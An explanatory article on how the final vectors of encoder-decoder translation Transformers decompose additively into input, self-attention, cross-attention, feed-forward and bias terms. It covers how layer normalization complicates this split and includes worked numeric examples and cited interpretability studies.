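# Additive decomposition of Transformer representations in encoder-decoder translation models

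## How an encoder-decoder translation model produces a word

A Transformer is a neural network that represents each piece of a text as a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) and revises these vectors layer by layer. Each part of the network adds its output to the vector already there, so the final vector is a sum with one term per part. Additive decomposition separates a vector into these terms. Translation models are a good test case because they work from two texts at once, the sentence to translate and the translation so far.

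The Transformer began as a translation system. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the translation one piece at a time while reading those vectors. This design was standard for some years, but large language models, which have a decoder and no separate encoder, have since taken over much of the field. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most teams in the main translation contest of 2025 used a large language model, and that the best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

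Encoder-decoder models are still used where speed and memory are tight, and for some rare languages. Firefox translates web pages on the user's device with small models that each handle one language direction (Mozilla, *Overview of Translations*). *Beyond Decoder-only* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the encoder with a large language model, kept a light translation decoder, and matched or beat a range of other systems while running 2.4 to 6.5 times faster. Meta trained both an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model, and *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the encoder-decoder model translated better out of low-resource languages, though it can write only about 250 languages and the decoder-only model about 1,000. The researchers could not tell whether the architecture or the training explains the difference.

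### From words to vectors

The German sentence *Ich habe den Hund gesehen* means "I have seen the dog." German puts the participle *gesehen* at the end, so a model that has already written *I have* needs information from the end of the German sentence to produce the next word, *seen*.

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues built a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, shared by English and German, using byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. A common word like *Hund* will usually be one token, while a rare compound will be several. This example treats each word as one token, so the source sentence has seven tokens, including the full stop and a special end-of-sentence marker.

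Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers that the model learns in training. In the base model of 2017, $d$ is 512. The attention operation takes no account of word order, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on the position:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2k)} = \sin\!\big(pos/10000^{2k/d}\big), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2k+1)} = \cos\!\big(pos/10000^{2k/d}\big)$$

Each value of $k$ gives a wave of a different length, from about six positions to more than 60,000. The exact encoding matters little, since Vaswani and colleagues got nearly identical results with learned position vectors. The vector that enters the bottom layer is the embedding multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$, plus this position encoding.

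### Attention and the encoder

The encoder is a stack of six layers with two sub-layers each, self-attention and a feed-forward network. Attention is the operation that moves material between positions. It takes a vector $x$ at the position that is reading and a set of vectors $y_1, \dots, y_J$ that it can read from. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Head $h$ computes a query from $x$, and a key and a value from every $y_j$:

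$$q^h = W_Q^h x + b_Q^h, \qquad k_j^h = W_K^h y_j + b_K^h, \qquad v_j^h = W_V^h y_j + b_V^h$$

The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for that position. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into attention weights that are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_j^h = \frac{\exp\!\big(q^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{d_h}\big)}{\sum_{j'=1}^{J} \exp\!\big(q^h \cdot k_{j'}^h / \sqrt{d_h}\big)}$$

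Here $d_h$ is the size of one head, 64 in a model with eight heads. The division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ has a practical reason. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance 64. Scores that large would push the softmax to where it hardly responds to small changes, and training would slow down. Each head then averages the values with its weights, and an output projection $W_O$ maps the joined results of all $H$ heads back to $d$ numbers:

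$$z^h = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j^h v_j^h, \qquad \mathrm{Attn}(x; y_1, \dots, y_J) = W_O\,[z^1; \dots; z^H] + b_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z^h + b_O$$

The last step splits $W_O$ into one block of columns per head. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) writes attention this way because it shows the output as a sum over heads and, within each head, over the positions that head attends to. All the nonlinearity is in the attention weights $\alpha$.

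The 2017 Transformer formulas omit the bias vectors $b$ in attention. *Why bother with geometry?* (Mickus and Vázquez, 2023) includes them, which is right for an additive decomposition because a bias is the same vector for every sentence, so what it adds comes from neither the German nor the English.

In self-attention the $y_j$ are the vectors of the same sentence. The encoder's vector for *habe* can draw on *gesehen* and the other way round, which is how the model can come to represent the two as one verb form. The feed-forward sub-layer then treats each position on its own:

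$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

$W_1$ expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and $W_2$ reduces it back to 512. A nonlinear function $\phi$ is applied between them. Vaswani and colleagues used $\max(0, \cdot)$, which sets negative numbers to zero, while Mickus and Vázquez used swish, which is smoother.

Two more operations surround every sub-layer. The residual connection adds the sub-layer's input back to its output. Layer normalization then rescales the result. For a vector $u$ whose components have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

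$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = g \odot \frac{u - m\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + b$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and the model learns the gain $g$ and the bias $b$. In the 2017 design a sub-layer therefore passes on $\mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$.

After six layers, the encoder has produced seven vectors $e_1, \dots, e_7$, one per source token. It runs once per sentence, and the decoder uses the same seven vectors at every step. Each vector combines information from several tokens. Ferrando and colleagues traced the encoder's outputs back to its inputs in a German-English model and estimated that 41% came from the token at the same position and the rest from the other tokens in the sentence.

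### The three sub-layers of a decoder layer

Suppose the decoder has produced *I have*, which is called the target prefix. The decoder adds a special start marker before the prefix and processes it much as the encoder processes the German, using embeddings and position encodings. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, where *have* is the input. This vector starts as the embedding of *have*, and by the top of the stack the model must turn it into a vector that predicts *seen*.

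Each of the six decoder layers has three sub-layers. With $x$ for the vector at position $p$ on its way into a layer, $x_0, \dots, x_p$ for the decoder's vectors up to and including that position, and a separate set of learned matrices for each sub-layer, the steps are the ones that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sub-layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder*, set out:

$$x' = \mathrm{LN}\big(x + \mathrm{Attn}_{\text{self}}(x;\; x_0, \dots, x_p)\big)$$
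$$x'' = \mathrm{LN}\big(x' + \mathrm{Attn}_{\text{cross}}(x';\; e_1, \dots, e_J)\big)$$
$$x''' = \mathrm{LN}\big(x'' + \mathrm{FFN}(x'')\big)$$

Self-attention comes first and uses only the target prefix. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. The mask is needed during training because the whole English sentence is present, and the model could otherwise copy the next word instead of predicting it.

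Cross-attention comes second, and it is the only place where information from the German sentence enters the decoder. Its queries come from the decoder, but its keys and values come from the encoder's output. Suppose that in one head the scaled scores for our example are 3 for *gesehen*, 1 for *Hund* and 0 for each of the other five source tokens (the numbers are invented). The softmax gives *gesehen* a weight of 0.72, *Hund* 0.10 and the others 0.04 each, so the head's output is mostly the value vector at *gesehen*. Apart from the biases, cross-attention adds up only vectors computed from the source sentence. The prefix still affects the weights, because the query comes from the position of *have*. If the prefix had been *I have seen the*, the same head might have put most of its weight on *Hund*.

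The attention weights over the seven source tokens sum to 1 at every step, whether the next word depends heavily on the German or hardly at all. They show how attention is divided among the source tokens, but they can't measure how much the source matters relative to the prefix.

The feed-forward sub-layer comes last and takes no input from other positions, but it is the largest of the three. Yang and colleagues count 12.6 million weights in the feed-forward sub-layers of the base decoder, against 6.3 million each for self-attention and cross-attention, so the feed-forward sub-layers hold half of the decoder layers' weights.

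### From the last vector to a word

The top layer leaves a single vector $x_{\text{final}}$ at the last position. The model multiplies it by an output matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives about 37,000 scores, and a softmax turns those into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token} = w \mid \text{source, prefix}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W x_{\text{final}})_w$$

A token's score is the dot product of its row of the output matrix with the decoder's final vector. Scores are exponentiated to give probabilities, so a token that scores 2 points higher than another is about 7.4 times as probable. Vaswani and colleagues used the same matrix for the embeddings and the output, so *seen* scores high when the final vector points in the direction of the embedding of *seen*. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

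Always taking the most probable token can lead to a worse sentence. Suppose that after *I* the model gives *have* a probability of 0.5 and *saw* 0.4, and that the best next token has a probability of 0.6 after *have* and 0.9 after *saw*. The two-token sequence starting with *have* then has a probability of 0.30, and the one starting with *saw* has 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping a fixed number of partial translations, extending each with every possible token, and again keeping only the best. Vaswani and colleagues kept four partial translations at each step, and Mickus and Vázquez kept twelve.

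In forced decoding, the researcher skips the search and feeds the decoder a reference translation, regardless of what the model would have written, then records the vectors and probabilities at each position. Two models, or two stages in the training of one model, can then be given the same prefix, which makes their vectors easier to compare. Yang and colleagues used forced decoding to estimate how much of the source sentence the decoder's vectors retain, by training a small extra decoder on those vectors and measuring how probable it made the true source sentence. The drawback is that the model may never have produced the prefix on its own.

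### Scoring translations and alignments

Studies of these models rely on a few automatic scores. BLEU counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, lowers the score if the translation is too short, and usually runs from 0 to 100. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict a translation's quality, given the source and a reference. Both scores only approximate translation quality. Alastruey and colleagues argue that BLEU does not measure whether a translation keeps the meaning. Kocmi and colleagues found that in the 2025 contest, the system with the best automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse than the top systems in human evaluation.

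Alignment error rate measures how much the links between source and target words extracted from a model differ from links that human annotators drew, with 0 for perfect agreement. Researchers usually extract these links from a Transformer by pairing each target word with the source word that has the highest cross-attention weight. In the fifth of six decoder layers, Ferrando and colleagues got an error rate of 47.7% from raw attention weights, and 41.4% when they replaced each weight with the length of the vector that attention adds for that source word. So the vectors hold information that the weights lack, even about the source alone.

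Ferrando and colleagues also pointed out that most work on interpreting translation models had looked only at source words. In the example, the prefix *I have* makes a participle very likely even without the German verb. The model has also learned patterns of English from millions of sentence pairs, and these are stored in its weights rather than in the source or the prefix. Explaining why the decoder picks *seen* therefore means working out how much the source, the target prefix and the weights each contributed.

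## Why residual connections make the final representation a sum

The decoder adds the outputs of 18 sub-layers to its vector at *have* before predicting *seen*. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. They studied small decoder-only language models and described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. They trace this construction to highway networks and LSTMs, two earlier kinds of neural network, and do not claim that their points are new.

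Leave layer normalization out for the moment. Let $r_0$ be the vector that enters the bottom decoder layer (the embedding of *have* with its position encoding) and $o_k$ the output of sub-layer $k$. Then

$$r_k = r_{k-1} + o_k, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad r_K = r_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} o_k$$

With $K = 18$, the final vector is the sum of 19 vectors: the embedding and six outputs each from the self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward sub-layers. Each encoder vector is likewise a sum of 13 vectors. This decomposition is still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, unrolls the Transformer into the same equation and also leaves out normalization for simplicity.

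The equation holds even when the sub-layers are nonlinear, because each sub-layer outputs a vector $o_k$ and the residual connection adds that vector to the stream. A later sub-layer can remove an earlier term's effect only by adding a vector that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that this happens. Some feed-forward neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mostly to the current token and seem to add the negative of what is already in the stream. A large term may therefore have little effect on the final vector because another term cancels most of it.

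A real translation model has layer normalization, and a researcher usually wants to go further than the sub-layers, to the words behind them. That takes three premises:

1. Residual connections add.
2. An attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, once its weights are fixed.
3. Layer normalization is linear, once its standard deviation is fixed.

By design, each Transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since even ResNets, the closest relatives in wide use, apply nonlinear functions to the stream. In a Transformer, the only operation applied to the stream besides addition is layer normalization.

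### Attention with fixed weights

Writing out the value vectors in the output of head $h$ gives

$$W_O^h z^h = \sum_{j} \alpha_j^h\, W_O^h W_V^h\, y_j \;+\; W_O^h b_V^h$$

Because the weights $\alpha_j^h$ add up to 1, the weighted sum leaves the bias unchanged. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, use this step in a full derivation for BERT, an encoder-only language model. For given weights, the head multiplies every $y_j$ by the same matrix $W_O^h W_V^h$ and then by the scalar $\alpha_j^h$. If $y_j is itself a sum, the output splits into corresponding terms, so one can trace a cross-attention output back through the encoder towards individual German words. The sum over sub-layers doesn't require treating the weights as given, since it takes each attention output as a single term. A feed-forward sub-layer applies a nonlinear function to its input, so its output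 usually stays a single term too.

The weights also depend on the encoder's vectors. In the earlier example, *gesehen* had a score of 3 and a weight of 0.72. Suppose the encoder's vector for *gesehen* were twice as long. The key and the value are both computed from this vector, so (ignoring biases) both would double. The score would rise to 6 and the weight to 0.98. The word's part of the head's output would grow from 0.72 to 1.96 times the original value vector, compared with 1.44 times if the weight were fixed. The weight of *Hund* would drop from 0.10 to below 0.01, even though its own vector and score stayed the same.

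The formula is linear only because it treats the $\alpha$s as fixed, although the model computes them from the whole German sentence and the whole prefix.

### Layer normalization with a fixed standard deviation

Subtracting the mean, the first step of layer normalization, is multiplication by a fixed matrix, the centring matrix $C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. With the gains on the diagonal of a matrix $G$, the whole operation is

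$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \frac{1}{\sigma(u)}\, G\,C\,u + b$$

Only $\sigma(u)$ stands in the way of linearity. Ferrando and colleagues give the version for a sum of vectors:

$$\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_k u_k\Big) = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma(u)}\, G\,C\,u_k + b, \qquad u = \sum_k u_k$$

Normalization divides every part by the standard deviation of the complete sum. For example, with gains of 1 and no bias, let $u_1 = (4, 0, 2, 2)$ and $u_2 = (1, 1, 3, -1)$. Their sum is $(5, 1, 5, 1)$, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so it normalizes to $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Centring each part and dividing by 2 gives $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, -1)$, which add up to the same vector. Dividing each centred part by its own standard deviation would give the wrong total, $(1.41, -1.41, 1.41, -1.41)$.

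If we double $u_2$ and leave $u_1$ unchanged, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 2 to 3.16. The part from $u_1$ shrinks from $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ to $(0.63, -0.63, 0, 0)$, and the part from $u_2$ grows by only 26%. Each part depends on all the others through the divisor. Mickus and colleagues list this as the main caveat of their own decomposition, whose terms add up but are not independent because the scaling always depends on the size of earlier vectors.

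One can centre every part, as above, or leave the parts uncentred and subtract the mean once, in the term that holds the biases, as Mickus and colleagues do. The total is the same, but the individual terms differ slightly, so numbers from different studies should be compared only if they were computed the same way.

### Scale factors in post-norm and pre-norm models

How often a term goes through normalization depends on where the model puts it. The 2017 Transformer is post-norm, meaning that it normalizes the stream after every addition. With the means and biases gathered into one leftover vector $\tilde b_k = b_k - \tfrac{m_k}{\sigma_k} g_k$, a single step is

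$$r_k = \frac{g_k}{\sigma_k} \odot (r_{k-1} + o_k) + \tilde b_k$$

The next step multiplies all of this by $g_{k+1}/\sigma_{k+1}$, the one after that by $g_{k+2}/\sigma_{k+2}$, and so on to the top. Unrolled, with products taken component by component, the final vector is

$$r_K = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{g_j}{\sigma_j}\Big) \odot r_0 \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\prod_{j=k}^{K} \frac{g_j}{\sigma_j}\Big) \odot o_k \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{K} \frac{g_j}{\sigma_j}\Big) \odot \tilde b_k$$

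In a six-layer decoder, the embedding and the first self-attention output go through all 18 normalizations, and the last feed-forward output goes through one. The gains are learned constants, but each $\sigma_j$ varies with the sentence and position.

Repeated normalization can shrink early terms much more than late ones. After a normalization with gains near 1, the stream has a standard deviation of about 1. Adding an unrelated vector raises it, so the next normalization shrinks everything in the stream. For illustration, if every $\sigma_j$ were 1.25 and every gain 1, the last feed-forward output would keep 80% of its length and the embedding less than 2%. Learned gains can offset this, so the actual pattern has to be measured. Mickus and colleagues note that feed-forward outputs, which come last in each layer, go through fewer normalizations than attention outputs, and think this probably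 affects their size.

In a pre-norm model each sub-layer works on a normalized copy of the stream, while the stream itself only accumulates. One last normalization follows at the top. Using the layout that Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, set out, the final vector is

$$x_{\text{final}} = \mathrm{LN}_f(r_K) = \frac{g_f}{\sigma_f} \odot \Big(r_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} o_k\Big) + \tilde b_f$$

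All terms share one factor, regardless of which part of the network produced them. The internal normalizations matter only for tracing an output $o_k$ further back, to its sub-layer's input. Elhage and colleagues treat the scaling from these normalizations as a variable reweighting of the paths through the network, and warn that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

Both designs are common in translation. Marian, an open-source translation toolkit, builds post-norm models by default. M2M-100 and NLLB-200, Meta's models for 100 and 200 languages, are pre-norm, and so is Google's T5, which handles translation among other text tasks. T5 normalizes by dividing by the root mean square, without subtracting the mean or adding a bias, so $C$ and $b$ drop out of the formulas above. Ferrando and colleagues give equations only for post-norm models, although M2M-100 is one of the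 two models they analyse. For M2M-100, the equations have to be changed so that normalization applies to the input of each sub-layer.

Methods don't automatically carry over between pre-norm and post-norm models. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build a graph of a language model's components by fixing attention weights, feed-forward activations and standard deviations at their values from one run. Their derivation assumes pre-norm, and they say post-norm models need a different treatment, which they did not test.

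### What "exact" means

With the recorded attention weights and standard deviations, the decomposition is exact, so the sum reproduces the model's vector without approximation. When Mickus and colleagues checked this on BERT, the rebuilt vectors matched the real ones to within $10^{-7}$ in every component, which is about the size of a rounding error.

The decomposition is exact only for the input it was computed from. Suppose the German sentence had *gehört* ("heard") in place of *gesehen*, with the same prefix *I have*. The cross-attention outputs would change, and so would everything computed from them. The embedding of *have* would stay the same, but its term in the final sum would change because the standard deviations that scale it would change. We therefore can't predict the terms for the second sentence from those for the first, and have to run the model again to get them.

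A term also doesn't show how the output would differ without it. In the four-number example, $u_2$ adds nothing to the first two components of the normalized vector. But removing $u_2$ and normalizing again changes those components from $(1, -1)$ to $(1.41, -1.41)$, because the divisor is smaller.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this discrepancy in GPT-2 Small, a pre-norm language model. For each attention head, they computed what its output adds to the score of the correct next token when the standard deviation is held fixed. Then they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalized again, and recorded how much the score changed. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two numbers differed on average by 49% of the typical size of the real change, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.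 This error is large given that the comparison involves only the last normalization. Later sub-layers were not allowed to react to the missing output, which would be a further source of difference.

Scores computed with fixed values can still rank components roughly correctly. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component's output feeds into later attention heads and feed-forward sub-layers, then cut those connections and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the Pythia family of language models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the scores and the drop in prediction quality was between 0.72 and 0.96 within a layer. However, they describe their method as measuring contribution to the computation the model actually performed, which they distinguish from causal effect.

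### Models without layer normalization

If the input-dependent standard deviation is the problem, one can try to remove it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 Small by training it further on 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each standard deviation with a constant, its average over many tokens, and kept the centring, gains and biases, so each normalization became a fixed linear map plus a constant. Replacing all the normalizations at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model for a while after each replacement.

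The resulting models were slightly worse. On a filtered collection of web text, books and code, their loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. This means the probability they gave the correct token was about 2.5% to 9% lower on a geometric average. The largest model also failed badly on a few sequences in the unfiltered collection, which raised its mean loss from 2.4 to 130 while the median barely changed. As expected, the 49% error for attention heads fell to zero, because the two calculations are the same when the divisor is constant.

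This shows that a language model can learn to do without input-dependent scaling on nearly all text, but the scaling may still matter in a model that has it, because the extra training changed the residual stream itself. In GPT-2 Medium with normalization, the vector at the first token of a text reaches a length of about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions, so no single scaling constant suits both. In the retrained model, the first vector's length stays between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues also added a penalty during training that pushed standard deviations towards a common value.

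Some components affect the prediction mainly by changing the standard deviation that layer normalization divides by. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward sub-layer, with large output weights that shift the scores of all tokens by about the same amount. An equal shift leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a decomposition that treats the standard deviations as fixed attributes almost no effect to these neurons. But their long output vectors also raise the standard deviation, which shrinks all the other terms and makes the prediction less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the original model got worse, while the model without normalization did not change. The models without normalization were also overconfident, as expected if they had lost this control, though the researchers suspect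 other causes as well.

Nonlinearities other than normalization also make it hard to predict the effect of changing the input. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, a linear estimate of how the output would change if one swapped an internal vector for the vector from a different sentence. Its errors were about as large without normalization as with it, so most of the error must come from nonlinearity in the attention weights and the feed-forward sub-layers.

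Kanavalau and colleagues trained small pre-norm models (1 to 30 million parameters) from scratch on simple children's stories and gradually turned the internal normalizations into fixed maps, which raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. The final normalization was harder to remove. Without it, a model that already ranks the right token first can keep lowering its loss by making its final vector longer and its prediction more confident, so the scores keep growing. The researchers needed an extra penalty on the vector's length to prevent this. The version they recommend keeps the final normalization, and with it the one input-dependent factor that all terms of a pre-norm sum share.

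Neither group tested a translation model or a post-norm model. In a six-layer post-norm decoder, the embedding's term depends on the product of 18 standard deviations, so replacing them with constants could cause larger errors than it did in these experiments.

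## The sum by sub-layer and its five terms

A six-layer decoder adds 18 vectors to the embedding of *have*, which is too many to compare one by one. A sub-layer-wise decomposition groups them by the kind of sub-layer that wrote them. In 2022, Mickus and colleagues used this grouping for BERT and got four terms:

$$x_{\text{final}} = i + h + f + c$$

The input term $i$ is the embedding, rescaled by every layer normalization up to the top layer. The attention term $h$ is the sum of the outputs of BERT's 12 attention sub-layers, and the feed-forward term $f$ is the same sum for its 12 feed-forward sub-layers. The bias term $c$ combines the biases and the means that layer normalization subtracts. BERT also normalizes the embedding once before the first sub-layer, which gives $i$ one more scale factor and $c$ one more bias and mean.

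A translation decoder has two kinds of attention, and they read different texts. In October 2023, Mickus and Vázquez therefore replaced $h$ with a self-attention term $t$ (for target) and a cross-attention term $s$ (for source):

$$x_{\text{final}} = i + t + s + f + c$$

To define the terms for a post-norm decoder with $L$ layers, number the sub-layers from 1 at the bottom to $K = 3L$ at the top. Layer $\ell$ then has self-attention at $3\ell-2$, cross-attention at $3\ell-1$ and the feed-forward network at $3\ell$. Split each output into $o_k = \hat o_k + \beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ is the part that comes from the sub-layer's own biases and never changes. Finally, let $N_k$ stand for the combined rescaling by normalization $k$ and all later ones:

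$$N_k(v) = \Big(\prod_{k'=k}^{K} \frac{g_{k'}}{\sigma_{k'}}\Big) \odot v$$

The terms are

$$i = N_1(r_0), \qquad t = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} N_{3\ell-2}(\hat o_{3\ell-2}), \qquad s = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} N_{3\ell-1}(\hat o_{3\ell-1}), \qquad f = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} N_{3\ell}(\hat o_{3\ell})$$

$$c = b_K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} N_k\big(b_{k-1} + \beta_k - m_k \mathbf{1}\big), \qquad b_0 = 0$$

When the model predicts *seen*, $i$ comes from the embedding of *have* and its position encoding, and $s$ is the combined output of the six cross-attention sub-layers, which attend to the German vectors. The self-attention term $t$ also carries some German information, because from the second layer up, the input to self-attention already contains cross-attention output.

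The feed-forward term is the hardest to decompose. Mickus and colleagues tested whether BERT's feed-forward sub-layers are close enough to linear to be split by input, as attention can be. They fitted a linear regression from each sub-layer's inputs to its outputs, using almost 900,000 word pieces of English parliamentary text. Depending on the layer, the regression left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, so treating $f$ as purely linear would miss much of the variation in its output.

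### Computing the terms

A single run of the model provides everything the formulas need:

1. Run the model on the source sentence and the prefix. At the position of interest, store the embedding $r_0$, the raw output $o_k$ of every sub-layer, and the mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of every normalization.
2. Subtract the constant part $\beta_k$ from each output.
3. Multiply what remains by the gains of normalization $k$ and all later ones, and divide it by their standard deviations.
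4. Add the results by type, compute $c$ from its own formula, and check that the five terms add up to the model's vector.

Computing $c$ from its own formula lets us check the decomposition by summing the five terms. If $c$ were defined as whatever the other four terms leave over, the sum would come out right even if those terms were wrong.

The derivation that Mickus and colleagues give for BERT suggests a simpler method, which keeps a running total for each term. At each sub-layer, we add $\hat o_k$ to the total for its type and $\beta_k - m_k\mathbf{1}$ to $c$. We then multiply all the totals by $g_k/\sigma_k$ and add $b_k$ to $c$. After every sub-layer, the totals add up to the vector in the stream, so the same pass also gives the decomposition at every depth.

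This example uses a decoder with a single post-norm layer, four dimensions, gains of 1 and no biases. The embedding is $(2, 0, -2, 0)$ and self-attention adds $(0, 2, 0, -2)$. Their sum $(2, 2, -2, -2)$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so normalization halves it to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. Cross-attention adds $(1, -3, -1, 3)$, which gives $(2, -2, -2, 2)$ and, after normalization, $(1, -1, -1, 1)$. The feed-forward sub-layer adds $(1, 3, -1, -3)$, which gives $(2, 2, -2, -2)$, and the last normalization produces the final vector $(1, 1, -1, -1)$.

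Every standard deviation is 2, so each vector shrinks by half at every normalization it goes through:

| Written by | Raw vector | Normalizations | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0, −2, 0) | 3 | $i$ = (0.25, 0, −0.25, 0) |
| Self-attention | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 3 | $t$ = (0, 0.25, 0, −0.25) |
| Cross-attention | (1, −3, −1, 3) | 2 | $s$ = (0.25, −0.75, −0.25, 0.75) |
| Feed-forward | (1, 3, −1, −3) | 1 | $f$ = (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −1.5) |
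| Biases and means | none | | $c$ = (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The four nonzero terms add up to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. In the second and fourth components, $s$ has the opposite sign to the final vector, but $f$ outweighs it. The raw outputs of cross-attention and the feed-forward sub-layer have the same length, 4.47, but $f$ is twice as long as $s$ because it goes through one fewer normalization.

Rounding errors complicate this check on real models. Mickus and Vázquez required every component of the sum to match the model's vector to within $10^{-8}$ plus $10^{-5}$ times the component's size. To meet this, they had to compute with 64-bit numbers, although they had trained the models with 16-bit numbers. When a component is close to zero, the tolerance is only about $10^{-8}$. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so when terms of size 1 cancel almost completely, the result can easily be off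 by $10^{-7}$.

Passing the check shows that no vector is missing and that the scale factors are right, but not that each vector is in the right group. For example, a programming error that put the cross-attention biases into $f$ would not change the total.

### The bias term

The formula for $c$ above corrects index errors in the one Mickus and Vázquez printed. The last three sums in the printed formula run over layers $l$, counted from 0, but use the sub-layer index $\lambda$ inside, where it is undefined. The indices $\lambda+1$, $\lambda+2$ and $\lambda+3$ should be $3l+1$, $3l+2$ and $3l+3$. The bias of the value vectors also lacks a head index, although each head has its own bias.

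It is easy to derive $c$ again from a single step of the decoder:

$$r_k = \frac{g_k}{\sigma_k} \odot \big(r_{k-1} + \hat o_k + \beta_k - m_k\mathbf{1}\big) + b_k$$

In this step, $c$ includes the sub-layer's constant $\beta_k$, the subtracted mean, and the normalization's bias $b_k$. The first two enter before normalization $k$, so the factor $N_k$ applies to both. The bias is added after normalization $k$, so the next normalization is the first to rescale it. This is why $b_{k-1}$ appears next to $\beta_k$ in the formula, and why the last bias, $b_K$, has no scale factor.

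For a feed-forward sub-layer, $\beta_k$ is just the output bias $b_2$. For attention it is

$$\beta_k = b_O + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h b_V^h$$

Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so they multiply $b_V^h$ by 1 wherever the head attends and do not appear here.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) splits attention outputs by the word they come from and instead leaves the value bias in each word's vector. In the earlier example, *gesehen* has an attention weight of 0.72, so its vector would include 0.72 times the bias. The sum is the same either way, but leaving the bias in makes even a word whose embedding carried no information appear to add something.

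The term $c$ does not include every bias. The query and key biases can act only through the attention weights, and the first feed-forward bias $b_1$ is inside the nonlinear function. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study that reuses the 2022 sum for a chess-playing Transformer, points out that a bias inside an activation function can't be separated out as a constant. If we count the biases of all heads in a sub-layer as one vector, a decoder layer has 13 bias vectors, and $c$ includes eight of them. Self-attention can also transform a bias that is already in the stream and add the result back to the stream, and the sub-layer-wise sum counts that result as part of $t$.

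The biases are constants, but $c$ changes from sentence to sentence because the means and standard deviations do. Each part of $c$ is a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Mickus and colleagues count 50 such vectors for BERT-base, so $c$ always lies in a 50-dimensional subspace of the model's 768-dimensional space. The same count for an 18-sub-layer decoder gives 37 vectors: 18 for the biases inside the sum, 18 for the means, and $b_K$.

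Even so, $c$ contains some information about the text. Mickus and colleagues trained a classifier to guess, from $c$ alone, the word pieces that BERT has to predict. It was right 9.7% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing *the*. Since the biases are the same for every sentence, the improvement must come from the means and standard deviations.

BERT's output layer also depends on the offset $c$. When Mickus and colleagues gave it only the feed-forward term $f$, it predicted 1.4% of the word pieces correctly, compared with 48.8% for $f + c$ and 57.3% for the complete vector. The feed-forward term does contain the information, since a newly trained classifier got 53.8% from $f$ alone. BERT's output layer fails without $c$ because it was trained on vectors that include it.

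### Opening the cross-attention term

With the attention weights fixed, each head is a linear map, so $s$ can be split into much smaller pieces. One can split it by head, by source position, or both:

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{J} s_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} N_{3\ell-1}\big(\alpha_j^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h} W_V^{\ell,h}\, e_j\big)$$

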